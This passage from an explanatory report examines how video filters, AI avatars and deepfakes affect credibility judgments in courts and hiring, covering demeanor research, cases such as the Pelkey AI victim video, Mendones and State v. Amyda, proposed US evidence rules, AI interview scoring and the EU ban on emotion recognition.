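If observers knew who was using a filter and how much it helped, they could subtract its effect, which would return accuracy to 55% in the model. But nobody knows how much a particular filter helps a particular witness, so telling observers about a filter can lead them to overcorrect and unfairly penalize its user. An observer who subtracts 1.0 for a filter that added only 0.5 will believe an honest user 45% of the time.

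The Teams experiments offer some evidence about both risks. Viewers easily recognized the avatars and trusted the speakers less, but they apparently did not discount retouched video similarly. About 45% cited gaze and eye contact as a reason for their verdict on a retouched clip, compared with 42% for an original one. This does not directly test disclosure, because nobody told participants what each speaker had changed. Retouching also does not change gaze direction.

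In earlier experiments, warning listeners about poor audio did not stop it from lowering their opinion of the speaker, which is another reason for caution. A notice also cannot restore lost information, so a judge who learns that software corrected a witness's gaze still does not know where the witness was looking.

### Autistic speakers

Some honest people are more likely than others to seem deceptive. In *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, Lim, Young and Brewer (2021) left 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults alone with an envelope of money. They asked everyone not to take it and to answer an interviewer's questions truthfully afterward. Nobody took the money. Each of 1,410 observers then watched one interview, and about half of them rated how deceptive the person seemed on a scale from 2 to 12. They rated the autistic speakers 0.86 points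 more deceptive than the non-autistic speakers (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.33).

The model shows why a filter might be fair here. If irrelevant cues lower an honest autistic speaker's average score by 0.5, the observer believes that person 45% of the time, compared with 55% for other honest speakers. A filter that adds 0.5 removes the difference. It would also help an autistic person who was lying, but only enough to be believed as often as other liars. Whether raising a speaker's score counts as manipulation therefore depends partly on what the score was before filtering.

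Gaze correction might be the wrong filter, however. About 28% of the observers who judged deception mentioned averted gaze as a reason. But the autistic speakers averted their gaze 35% of the time and the others 29%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither averted gaze, fidgeting, nor taking figures of speech literally explained the difference in ratings. Observers were reacting to something the researchers had not isolated, and correcting the speakers' gaze might not have changed it.

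Removing the video entirely could help more than filtering it. *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview* (Logos, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of job interviews in which observers saw either a video or a transcript. Non-autistic candidates seemed more confident and better at communicating to observers who saw the video than to those who read the transcript, but autistic candidates gained no such advantage from video. The study included only 14 autistic and 18 non-autistic candidates, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that a transcript can treat autistic candidates more fairly without misrepresenting anyone.

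Explaining the behavior can also reduce suspicion. After their first rating, Lim and colleagues asked observers to suppose that the speaker was autistic and rate them again. The difference in perceived deception between autistic and non-autistic speakers shrank to 0.20 points and was no longer significant. Observers were asked to suppose the same about the non-autistic speakers, so general goodwill toward autistic people is unlikely to explain the whole change. The autistic speakers still seemed less competent, and in real life they would have to reveal a diagnosis to get the benefit, whereas a filter would let them keep it private.

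Autistic witnesses do not always face this penalty. Lim and colleagues cite another experiment in which mock jurors found autistic and non-autistic witnesses equally credible. Those witnesses were describing a first-aid incident, with no interviewer and no obvious reason to lie. The penalty may appear mainly when observers are looking for deceit, as they would be when questioning a suspect.

### Stammering

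Unusual speech does not always make a speaker seem less trustworthy. In *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer*, Maras, Park and colleagues (2025) found that mock jurors rated witnesses who stammer as less confident than other witnesses but more likeable and trustworthy. Giving jurors information about stammering raised the likeability and trustworthiness ratings further but did not make the witnesses seem more confident. Software that smoothed out a stammer might therefore make a witness seem more confident but less trustworthy, so hiding a disability will not necessarily improve credibility.

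Maras and colleagues also found that trying to hide a stammer can reduce what a witness says. They showed a short film of a fight to 26 people who stammer and 41 who do not, then interviewed them about it. Overall, the groups recalled similar amounts and were about equally accurate. But when describing the event in their own words, those who stammer gave an average of 38 correct details, compared with 47 for the others. Some of those who stammer said they avoided difficult words or left things out because they worried about how they were coming across.

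Detail is one of the better cues to honesty, so a witness who says less in order to sound fluent may seem less credible to an observer who relies on detail. If a voice filter eased the witness's worry about sounding fluent, the witness might give a fuller account, which would improve the evidence itself. But if the filter's delay made speaking harder, the witness might say less. A test of these filters would have to measure what witnesses say as well as how they sound.

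### Averted gaze as respect

A simpler argument for gaze correction is that observers may mistake cultural differences in eye contact for signs of lying. The Advocate notes that many Indigenous cultures place less emphasis on eye contact in conversation, and that some people consider it disrespectful or intrusive in certain circumstances. The magazine adds that credibility judgments fail most often between cultures, and that the danger is especially acute because racialized groups are overrepresented in prison and underrepresented among judges and prosecutors.

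Here a gaze filter changes the feature that causes the misunderstanding. It could protect an honest witness from a judge who mistakes respect for evasion. But it does so by making the witness appear to do something they may consider rude. A stare the witness never gave could offend a relative or elder watching the hearing. A judge who understood the custom would also lose a sign of respect, and one who didn't would have no reason to learn about it.

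Whether witnesses can choose to use the filter matters for this reason too. A witness who turns it on to avoid a misunderstanding is controlling how they come across. If a court required it for everyone, it would remove the advantage to liars but also make some witnesses appear to break their own rules of politeness. If the filter became common but remained optional, people who refused it could seem even more evasive than they do now. Hiding every speaker's eyes would avoid both problems, but it would also hide most of the face's other signals.

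### What disappears with the cue

People look at faces for supposed signs of lying, but also to tell whether someone is upset, has misunderstood a question or wants to speak. Navajas Fernández and colleagues cite research in which simple avatars conveyed facial reactions, gaze and turn-taking poorly. They also cite a study of meetings that found realistic movement more important than realistic appearance. Avatars that followed the speaker's head and face helped people understand emotions, while avatars that were static or moved artificially were harder to read. A witness's avatar could therefore look convincing in a still picture but hide her confusion when she tried to answer.

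A blank face also affects how credible a person seems. Lim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies, which found that observers judged rape complainants more credible when they showed distress, such as crying, than when they showed little emotion or smiled. If an avatar failed to reproduce a complainant's tears, it would replace a sign of distress with an appearance of calm, and some observers would find her less credible as a result, even though no one intended to deceive them.

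The meta-analysis supports both views. People respond to trauma in different ways, so distress is a poor test of whether a complaint is true, and hiding facial expressions might protect a truthful complainant who does not cry. But software that added distress could exploit observers' tendency to believe complainants who show it. Hiding everyone's expressions would prevent both problems, provided observers understood that nobody's face could show emotion.

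Losing these signals can also cause harm when no one is judging honesty. Logos and colleagues describe autistic adults who said that healthcare professionals underestimated how serious their condition was because their body language showed so little. A filter that flattened expressions could put other people in the same position. In a medical assessment for a disability claim, someone in pain might have to convey it through words alone, which not everyone can do well.

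### Filters on the viewer's side

Software can also change what an observer sees without changing what the speaker sends. A judge who blurred every witness's face would prevent liars from choosing their own filter. Like a screen at an orchestra audition, the blur would hide a cue without letting any speaker improve it, so it best fits the argument that filters remove noise. But observers may also treat people worse when their faces are blurred.

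*Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions* (Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments, with about 200 people each, on whether blurring a person's face makes others treat them more selfishly. Participants divided $2 between themselves and a partner who had no say in the split. Sometimes software blurred the partner's face into a coarse grid of colored squares. In the first two experiments, participants saw only a photograph of each partner, and they gave blurred partners 14 and 29 cents less on average. In the third, they first talked to each partner for 30 seconds on a video call, and they gave blurred partners 17 cents less. Across the experiments, blurring increased selfishness by about 15%.

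The researchers attribute this to depersonalization. People may feel less guilty about treating someone badly when they cannot see that person's face. The live experiment makes the finding more relevant to remote hearings because a short conversation did not remove the effect.

In a second game, meant to represent more impartial decisions, participants divided $2 between their partner and the World Food Programme, so they had nothing to gain themselves. Blurring made no significant difference in the first experiment, increased giving to the charity in the second, and reduced it in the third. Köbis and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation. The results give little support to the idea that hiding a face makes people more impartial, and they do not show that it makes people less impartial either.

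A judge does not keep the money that a claimant loses, so the selfish choices in the first game may not carry over to court. An employer setting a salary or an insurer interviewing a claimant is closer to the game, because a less generous decision saves money. None of the participants had to decide whether their partner was telling the truth. An observer might judge the facts equally well whether a face is blurred or clear, but make a less merciful decision when it is blurred.

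The researchers also assigned the blur, so they do not know when people would choose it themselves. A parole board member could blur every prisoner as a rule, or only before refusing release, to make a hard decision easier. The prisoner could not tell which was happening, or even that the filter was on.

Köbis and colleagues ask whether people should have a right to know about such a filter, and whether the viewer should need their consent to use it. They acknowledge that knowing could itself cause stress, low self-esteem and a sense of powerlessness. In a hearing, knowing would at least be useful, because a witness who knows that the judge cannot see her face can say that she is confused or needs to stop, instead of waiting for the judge to notice.

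## How have courts handled altered and synthetic testimony?

American courts have ruled on fabricated recordings of witnesses and on a family's open use of AI to make a dead man appear to address the judge. Someone has used an avatar to argue a case in New York, but no well-known ruling concerns a witness who testified through an avatar, or who used gaze correction or retouching while testifying live. Some witnesses may have used these tools without anyone noticing.

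In the best-known case of a video filter in court, a Texas lawyer appeared as a kitten at a Zoom hearing in February 2021. Nobody was deceived, but he had to assure the judge that he was not a cat.

### The video of Christopher Pelkey

In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, an Army veteran, during a confrontation at a traffic light in Arizona. A court threw out the first jury's guilty verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defense and convicted him of manslaughter.

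The sentencing took place on May 1, 2025. Martinson's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (2025) reports that nearly 50 people submitted written statements on Pelkey's behalf and ten spoke. His sister, Stacey Wales, also played a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey spoke words she had written. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeal ruling at length, the likeness first said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It also said it was a true representation of who he had been and expressed forgiveness for Horcasitas. The video included real footage of Pelkey as well.

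The defense did not object. "I loved that AI," Judge Todd Lang told the family. He said they had demanded the maximum sentence but had still allowed Pelkey to "speak from his heart, as you saw it", according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025). Here Lang treated the speech as the family's view of Pelkey. But when he added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence," he spoke as if Pelkey himself had addressed the court. He also called the forgiveness "genuine" and said it fitted the character others had described.

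Lang sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years, the longest term available because prosecutors had not alleged any aggravating factors. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defense for seven.

On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but ordered a new sentencing. He argued that the video carried "undue emotional weight" and that the lifelike figure conveyed authority and authenticity. A 404 Media headline wrongly attributed the phrase "undue emotional weight" to the court. Because Horcasitas had not objected at the time, he had to show fundamental error, a harder test than in an ordinary appeal.

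The state replied that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother, believed he would have said these things, and had kept to the spirit of a statement he wrote before his death. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos shown at sentencings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

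The three judges compared the video with photographs from *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona case, which showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. The Arizona Supreme Court had thought the photographs came close to being unfairly prejudicial, but they recorded a real moment. The judges found the real footage in the video acceptable, but they wrote that the AI portion showed Pelkey's thoughts as his sister imagined them and "erases the interpretive distance" between the family's beliefs and his own voice. They added that "no disclaimer could cure that error".

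The problem was therefore that Lang credited the figure's forgiveness to Pelkey, even though he knew the figure was synthetic because it had said so. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) likewise says that disclosing the artificial origin did not fix this. This is only one judge's reaction, but it suggests that people can know from a label that a figure is synthetic and still respond to it as a person.

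The ruling is less convincing about how the video affected the sentence. The appeal judges acknowledged that they could not tell exactly how from the record, but they had no doubt that "it played a role". The avatar offered forgiveness, which one might expect to help Horcasitas, yet he received the longest term available. A forgiving victim may have made the death seem a greater loss, or Lang might have chosen 10.5 years anyway after hearing from so many people who loved Pelkey. Wales says Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, although the ruling quotes several references to it.

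According to Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, Lang will also conduct the new sentencing, and Wales is prepared to read the same words aloud herself. The new sentencing cannot test what the face and voice added, because Lang has already seen the video and knows why the appeal court objected to it. If he imposed the same sentence again, that would not show that the avatar had made no difference the first time.

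The ruling also offers little guidance on filters, because the judges objected to words that Pelkey never spoke. A witness who uses gaze correction still speaks for herself, usually under oath, and the other side can cross-examine her. Arizona victims who make statements at sentencing do not face cross-examination, so nobody could test what the avatar said.

### A fabricated witness in Alameda County

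In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California civil case, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted videos of a witness to support their request for judgment without a trial. Judge Victoria Kolakowski of Alameda County concluded that the videos were fake. The witness was a real person, but AI had generated her image and voice. Heaton, Cleary and Navin describe the case in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* as apparently one of the first in which a court caught a deepfake submitted as genuine evidence.

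Kolakowski imposed a terminating sanction, which ended the plaintiffs' case. She declined to refer them for criminal prosecution, which she considered "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial" (eDiscovery Today, 2025). The plaintiffs had contested her tentative ruling but did not attend the hearing.

She had noticed the fakes partly from how the witness looked and sounded. The people in the videos spoke in a monotone, lacked expression, did not pause where she expected them to, and used odd words, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. The mouth movements did not match the speech. Heaton and colleagues add that the face was nearly motionless, and the footage had strange cuts and seemed to repeat the witness's mannerisms.

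Kolakowski was judging whether a recording was real, not whether a person was lying, so the research on lie detection does not show that she was wrong to rely on these signs. A mouth that does not match the words is fairly specific to faulty synthesis or poor synchronization. A flat voice and a still face are more troubling signs because they also occur in some autistic people, people with Parkinson's disease and honest witnesses reading aloud.

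Suppose one witness video in 1,000 is fabricated, and a robotic manner appears in 80% of the fabricated videos and 5% of the genuine ones. A judge who flagged every robotic witness would flag, on average, 0.8 fakes and about 50 genuine recordings per 1,000 videos, so a flagged video would have only a 1.6% chance of being fake. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a robotic manner can justify investigating a recording but is a poor reason to reject it.

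Nobody knows how many better fakes courts have accepted. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which a confidential informant gave the US government fake audiovisual material, which led to a federal indictment in Texas over an event that never happened. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication came to light in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI produced the material. The people who write the federal evidence rules learned of the case because one judge mentioned it in a survey.

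The material in the Texas case caused harm before any trial, when investigators and prosecutors were deciding whom to charge, so a strict rule about what a jury may see would not have prevented the indictment.

### Avatars and hidden coaching

In 2025, Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in a New York appeal, used an AI-generated avatar to present his argument by video. Newsday reports that the judges realized within seconds that the speaker was not real. Dewald had permission to play a recorded argument but had not told the court that an avatar would deliver it. He later said he had hoped the avatar would speak without his usual stumbling.

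Dewald wanted the judges to consider his case without being distracted by how he spoke, which resembles the best argument for filters. A lawyer could have spoken for him, because an advocate does not give evidence and the court does not need to watch an advocate recall events. The judges objected mainly because nobody had told them about the avatar. A witness who sent an avatar would raise a more serious problem, because the court would need to know who was answering and whether anyone was helping.

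Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, describes this risk in *Behind the Digital Mask*. He had come across software that sends a "digital twin" to meetings while the user takes part off camera. He imagines a witness in a commercial case answering questions about events from years earlier. The avatar looks composed and maintains eye contact while the real witness searches old emails or reads answers someone has texted. To the questioner, the witness appears to remember everything unaided.

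The use of an avatar to hide coaching is hypothetical, but coaching during remote testimony already happens without avatars. In *The Florida Bar v. James* (2021), Florida's Supreme Court suspended a lawyer for 91 days for texting a witness about how to answer during a deposition (sworn questioning before trial). The deposition was by telephone, so the other lawyer could not see what the witness was doing. An avatar could also hide the witness's behavior in a video deposition, and it would give the questioner the false impression that they could see it.

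Schlegel also objects that avatars remove nervous gestures and hesitations that "speak volumes" about truthfulness. The evidence on demeanor gives little support to this claim, but his concern about coaching does not depend on it. A witness's eyes moving steadily from left to right are weak evidence of lying but quite good evidence of reading, and the questioner can then ask what is on the screen.

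US federal evidence rules entitle the other side to inspect a document that a witness uses to refresh their memory while testifying, but a lawyer has to know about the document to ask for it. Gaze correction can hide that a witness is reading as effectively as an avatar can, as long as the notes stay within the range of eye movement the software can correct.

### Federal rules on AI evidence

By December 2026, the United States had adopted no federal evidence rule specifically for deepfakes or AI output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes for the federal courts, distinguishes two problems in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025): machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, and a recording that is "a difficult-to-detect deepfake".

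The committee drafted Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence. Federal judges already check whether an expert witness has enough data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably. Rule 707 would apply the same test when a party offers a machine's conclusions without an expert to explain them. The committee took testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio (2026), while the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, considered it too broad.

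On May 7, 2026, the committee declined to advance either Rule 707 or a separate proposal on deepfakes, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In June, the committee above it sent Rule 707 back for revision and further study alongside the deepfake question, the law firm Proskauer reports. The rule makers planned a small conference on it for the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

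Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would not cover a gaze filter, because altered video of a witness's eyes is not an expert opinion. The rule could cover the output of software designed to detect filters or to score a witness's face for deception, if someone offered that output in court without an expert.

Under the deepfake proposal, Rule 901(c), a party who alleged that AI had fabricated a recording would first have to produce enough evidence to support that allegation. The party offering the recording would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. This is a higher standard than the ordinary rule, which requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the recording authentic.

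The committee has doubted for years that courts need such a rule. In 2024 it reported that federal courts had long dealt with forgeries under the existing rules, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, which also quotes experts who found the committee's approach too cautious. Waiting has an advantage, since a rule written around the flaws of today's fakes could soon be out of date, but the committee can learn only from fakes that someone discovers.

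Wang, Cerrone and Sevier argue that the rules rely on an unstated assumption when they leave authenticity to judges, jurors and cross-examining lawyers. According to their abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), the assumption is that these people can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for the process to work, or can at least recognize when they can't. Courts made a similar assumption about demeanor for most of the twentieth century, and research did not support it.

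### Why authentication rules miss a live filter

To authenticate an exhibit under the federal rules, a party has to show that the exhibit is what they claim it is. A lawyer who offers a video as a recording of a robbery must have some evidence that it records that robbery. When the lawyer calls Jane Smith to testify by video link, the lawyer claims only that Jane Smith is speaking, which is true even if software has redrawn her eyes.

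Nobody offers Smith's demeanor as an exhibit, either. The judge and jury observe it while she talks, so no party has to prove that it is genuine. Lawyers typically exchange exhibits before trial and can hire someone to examine them, but a witness can turn on a filter halfway through an answer. An expert who examined the recording afterward might have no unaltered original to compare it with.

In *Washington v. Puloka*, a 2024 murder case in Washington State, the defense offered a Snapchat video that it had enhanced with commercial AI software. The judge held a hearing on whether the relevant experts generally accepted the method, and excluded the enhanced version. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that the software's popularity with filmmakers did not persuade the judge because the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it.

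Webcam software that sharpens a dim picture or rebuilds muffled speech also adds detail that the equipment never captured, but a witness can use it on a call without any expert's approval. The difference in treatment is partly reasonable, since jurors in *Puloka* would have used the enhanced pixels to decide what happened at a shooting, while a witness's skin texture is not evidence of anything. It is harder to justify for rebuilt speech, because a wrong guess by the software could change a word of the testimony.

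Authentication rules work better against an impostor than against a real witness whose appearance or voice has been altered. If software puts Jane Smith's face on somebody else, the claim that Jane Smith is speaking is false, and the court can ask for proof of identity. An avatar falls somewhere between these cases, because the right person may be speaking through it but the image is not evidence that they are.

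Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 30, an older rule, comes closer to banning filters. It provides that in a recorded deposition, a person's "appearance or demeanor must not be distorted through recording techniques". Its drafters were thinking of camera angles, lighting and sound, so a witness could argue that her webcam settings are not a recording technique. But the rule's purpose favors applying it to filters, because a filter would mislead a jury watching the deposition in the same way as distorted lighting or camera angles. The rule covers only recorded depositions, however, and a lawyer who does not know about a filter cannot invoke it.

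### Rules on testifying by video

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 43 requires witnesses at a civil trial to testify in open court. A judge may allow live video from elsewhere only "for good cause in compelling circumstances and with appropriate safeguards". The official note that accompanied this wording in 1996 says inconvenience alone is not enough. It gives two main reasons for preferring in-person testimony: the ceremony of a trial encourages people to tell the truth, and the legal tradition values judging demeanor face to face.

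Lawyers disagree about whether the rule is still too strict. Those who would relax it point out that courts held many video hearings during the pandemic, and that video lets jurors see a live witness who would otherwise appear only in a written or recorded deposition. Defenders rely on the note's two reasons, demeanor and ceremony. Research on lie detection weakens the demeanor argument but largely does not affect the ceremony argument. Defenders can also point to the risk of hidden coaching, which does not depend on reading faces.

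Courts have also disagreed about whom they can compel to testify by video. A federal subpoena can generally require someone to attend a trial only within 100 miles of where they live or work. Some judges held that the distance to the courthouse does not matter when a witness testifies from a nearby office, because the witness is not traveling. The Ninth Circuit rejected this reading in *In re Kirkland* (2023), holding that a court in California could not compel a couple in the US Virgin Islands to testify by video. If rule makers adopted the more permissive reading, courts would compel more witnesses to testify remotely and would have more reason to decide what software those witnesses may use.

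The note to Rule 43 gives judges a basis for controlling filters. It calls for safeguards that identify the witness accurately and protect against influence by other people in the room, and states that "accurate transmission likewise must be assured". Video with software-generated eye movements is not an accurate transmission, though the drafters were probably thinking of dropped connections. A judge could therefore make turning off such software a condition of appearing by video, but the rule doesn't require judges to consider this.

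Court protocols for video hearings mostly deal with practical matters, such as finding a quiet room, staying on camera and not recording. Some restrict virtual backgrounds, but a witness could follow that rule and still use gaze correction. Few if any seem to require witnesses to disclose software that alters their face or voice. If a protocol doesn't mention such software, a witness whose new laptop applies it by default has probably broken no rule.

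The Canadian Judicial Council issued guidelines in 2024 on how courts themselves use AI. They tell judges not to delegate decisions to software, and they call for security, explainability and regular checks on a system's effects. They do not set rules for a witness's webcam, but they could still be relevant if the court's own video platform alters the video or audio, for example by relighting every face or rebuilding every voice, because the court would then have chosen the software.

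### Genuine video dismissed as fake

As more people learn about deepfakes, it becomes easier to deny that a real recording is genuine, an effect legal scholars call the liar's dividend. In 2023, during a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, the company's lawyers would not confirm that recorded remarks by Elon Musk were genuine, noting that he was often the target of deepfakes. The California judge called the argument deeply troubling because it would let famous people disown anything they had said on video.

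The Iowa Supreme Court decided *State v. Amyda* on October 9, 2026. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The police never found the device that recorded the video and could not trace the file's history. The defendant argued that AI could have fabricated the video, and that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made.

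The court upheld his conviction. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, explains that circumstantial evidence can authenticate a video, and that the woman's detailed identification was enough. Iowa also allows copies as evidence unless there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic. The defense lawyer cited well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, and the court held that speculation did not raise a genuine question.

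If the court had accepted the argument, any defendant could have challenged any recording by pointing out that deepfakes exist. This would have especially harmed victims of abuse, because a recording may be their only direct evidence and the abuser may have destroyed the device.

The problem with the decision is that a good fake may leave no evidence for a defendant to find. Without the device or the file's history, Amyda's lawyer had little to examine. The woman could confirm the room and the tattoo, but not the events, because she had been asleep. Fabrication is unlikely here because a forger would have had to reproduce all the details she recognized. A video of a stranger in an ordinary room would have less to support it. The standard for admitting a video is also low, and jurors who see it may still decide that it is fake, with or without good reason.

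Live witnesses could face the same accusation. Someone with a frozen picture, a flat voice or lips that lag behind the sound may look much like the woman in the Alameda County videos. Under the reasoning in *Amyda*, a lawyer should need something more specific than a strange appearance before asking a court to disregard the testimony. An honest witness who used a gaze correction filter to avoid looking shifty could give the other side what it needs, because it could then prove that software had altered her face. Amyda's lawyer could not show that about the video.

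## What do altered cues change in hiring and oversight?

Employers and overseers also judge candor by video, usually with fewer formal protections than a court. Researchers have tried gaze correction in simulated job interviews, but no published study appears to have tested whether a filter changes a real hiring decision. Researchers do not appear to have run even simulated tests for parole boards, regulators, inspectors, internal investigators or legislators.

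### How employers score video interviews

Live video interviews can be unstructured or structured. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and often gives the applicant one overall rating. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions and rates each answer on a scale that describes good and bad answers.

In a recorded interview, the applicant answers on-screen questions without a live interviewer. Applicants in the study by Suen and colleagues had three minutes for each of five questions, and the company did not let them watch or redo their answers. Some platforms allow two or three attempts, so an applicant whose filter slipped could record the answer again.

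A recruiter may watch the recorded interviews, or software may score them first. The software measures features of the words, voice or face, and a model trained on earlier interviews converts those measurements into a score. A filter that changes only the picture cannot affect a score calculated from a transcript. Cleaning up the sound could affect it, but mostly by preventing transcription errors, which would make the score fairer.

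Software that scores faces is easier to influence. *From Opacity to Transparency* describes a commercial platform that gives applicants an "affinity" score out of 100. The company defines affinity as a measure of traits such as politeness, trustworthiness and cooperation, and calculates it from facial movements such as raised eyebrows. A smile filter could therefore raise the score without making the applicant more cooperative, or lower it if the model associates a fixed smile with something undesirable.

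The same researchers gave 466 people a mock interview for a managerial job. They told one group that a person would evaluate the interview, a second that AI would, and a third that AI would, with an explanation of what it would look for. The second group averaged 61.4 for affinity, a measure that is supposed to include trustworthiness, while the other two each averaged 56.8. Yet the second group also admitted to making more things up than the first, by about 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. The affinity difference was only just significant (95% confidence interval about 0 to 9 points), and group averages cannot show whether the people who made more things up were the ones who scored higher.

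In a second experiment, 398 people applied by video for a real two-hour writing job that paid $50. Applicants who faced an AI whose criteria weren't explained again admitted to making more things up, but human evaluators rated their interviews 0.41 standard deviations lower than those of applicants who expected a person. Explaining the AI's criteria reduced this fabrication. *Do job candidates fake to AI?* (2025) also reports that people are more inclined to fake answers for an AI interviewer, and links this to their beliefs about how well AI can detect faking.

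### Exaggeration and structured questions

Psychologists use the term "impression management" for an applicant's efforts to make a good impression. These efforts can be honest, such as drawing attention to a real achievement, or deceptive, such as inventing one. In the five experiments reported in *Honest And Deceptive Impression Management In The Employment Interview*, 246 professional and 270 novice interviewers often failed to detect these tactics, especially the deceptive ones.

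The professionals in Suen and colleagues' study agreed little about which applicants were exaggerating, even though all the applicants had answered the same structured questions. Three professionals rated each applicant, and the consistency of their ratings was below 0.2, where 1 is perfect consistency.

Information from outside the interview can also make an interviewer suspicious. In *Liar at First Sight?*, 247 mock interviewers judged the same applicant, and those who had seen a poorer ranking of the applicant's qualifications beforehand thought the applicant had faked more. A filter that improves the first impression might reduce suspicion and make an exaggeration pass for confidence, though the experiment did not test this.

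Comparing the interview with the applicant's work may help evaluators detect invention. In the writing-job experiment, evaluators read a 200-word sample by each applicant before watching the interview. They rated invention highest in the group that later admitted to the most, at an average of 3.55 out of seven, compared with 2.92 for applicants who expected a human evaluator. But every evaluator read a sample, so the experiment did not measure how much reading it helped. The evaluators also scored each interview for 14 verbal features associated with truthful accounts. Those scores had a correlation of −0.13 with how much invention applicants admitted, which explains less than 2% of the variation and is far too weak to identify individual liars.

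The better argument for structured questions is that they reduce the influence of the interviewer's impressions. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi found that appearance, impression management and nonverbal behavior influenced interview ratings, particularly in unstructured interviews. Sackett and colleagues' 2022 review of hiring methods estimated that structured interview scores correlate with job performance at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. These correlations do not show how much of the improvement came from ignoring demeanor.

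A structured interview could limit how much a filter changes an applicant's score. Suppose an interviewer rates five answers and the applicant's communication skills from 1 to 5, then averages the six ratings. If a filter raises only the communication rating by one point, the average rises by 0.17. If the interviewer gave a single overall rating instead, the same improvement could raise it by a whole point.

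This protection depends on the interviewer keeping the ratings separate. If corrected eye contact raises the rating of every answer, much as looking at the camera raised ratings of ability in the Hiroshima experiment, averaging six inflated ratings does not remove the effect. A reviewer who scores the answers from a transcript avoids that problem but cannot assess how well the applicant speaks, and some jobs require speaking well.

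### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Recital 44* justifies the ban on the grounds that such systems are unreliable, that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that employers and schools have power over the people being analyzed.

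The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the ban to hiring, including recruitment and probation periods. An employer can't avoid the ban by arguing that it needs to catch dishonest applicants, because the safety exception covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud.

But the ban still allows many ways of scoring interviews. It covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, so software may still analyze the text of an answer. Software may also detect that someone is smiling, but not conclude that they are happy. In an example from the Commission, a school may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch them using unauthorized material, unless the software also infers something like anxiety. An employer could presumably track an applicant's gaze for the same purpose, and gaze correction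 could defeat that tracking.

Deception scores are harder to classify. The Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions as well as emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban itself mentions only emotions, although the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions. Recital 44 supports either reading, because it mentions intentions in describing the harm but only emotional states in describing what should be prohibited. A network that estimates how much an applicant invented may not be inferring an emotion or an intention. An affinity score is presented as a measure of personality, though the Commission warns companies not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, so judges may have to settle these questions.

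The Act classes AI hiring tools that fall outside the ban as high-risk, so companies will have to meet further obligations. These will apply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed the obligations partly because the technical standards were late, but they did not postpone the emotion ban.

Emotion recognition is also high-risk outside work and education, but it is not generally banned there, so the ban would not automatically stop a parole board or a regulator from using it on the people it interviews. The ban also does not limit what applicants do to their own faces, since a smile filter changes an expression without inferring an emotion.

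### Impostors in job interviews

A cosmetic filter changes how an applicant comes across, while impersonation misleads the employer about who is applying. In January 2025, the FBI (2025) warned that North Korean IT workers had used face-swapping software in video job interviews to hide their identities. An employer could correctly judge that such a worker is a good programmer and still pay the North Korean government and give one of its workers access to company systems.

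The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 100 US companies. The scheme used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans and generated more than $5 million. Its operators ran "laptop farms", where company laptops sat in the United States while the workers used them from abroad. HR Dive reports that in April 2026 the two men received prison sentences of 108 and 92 months.

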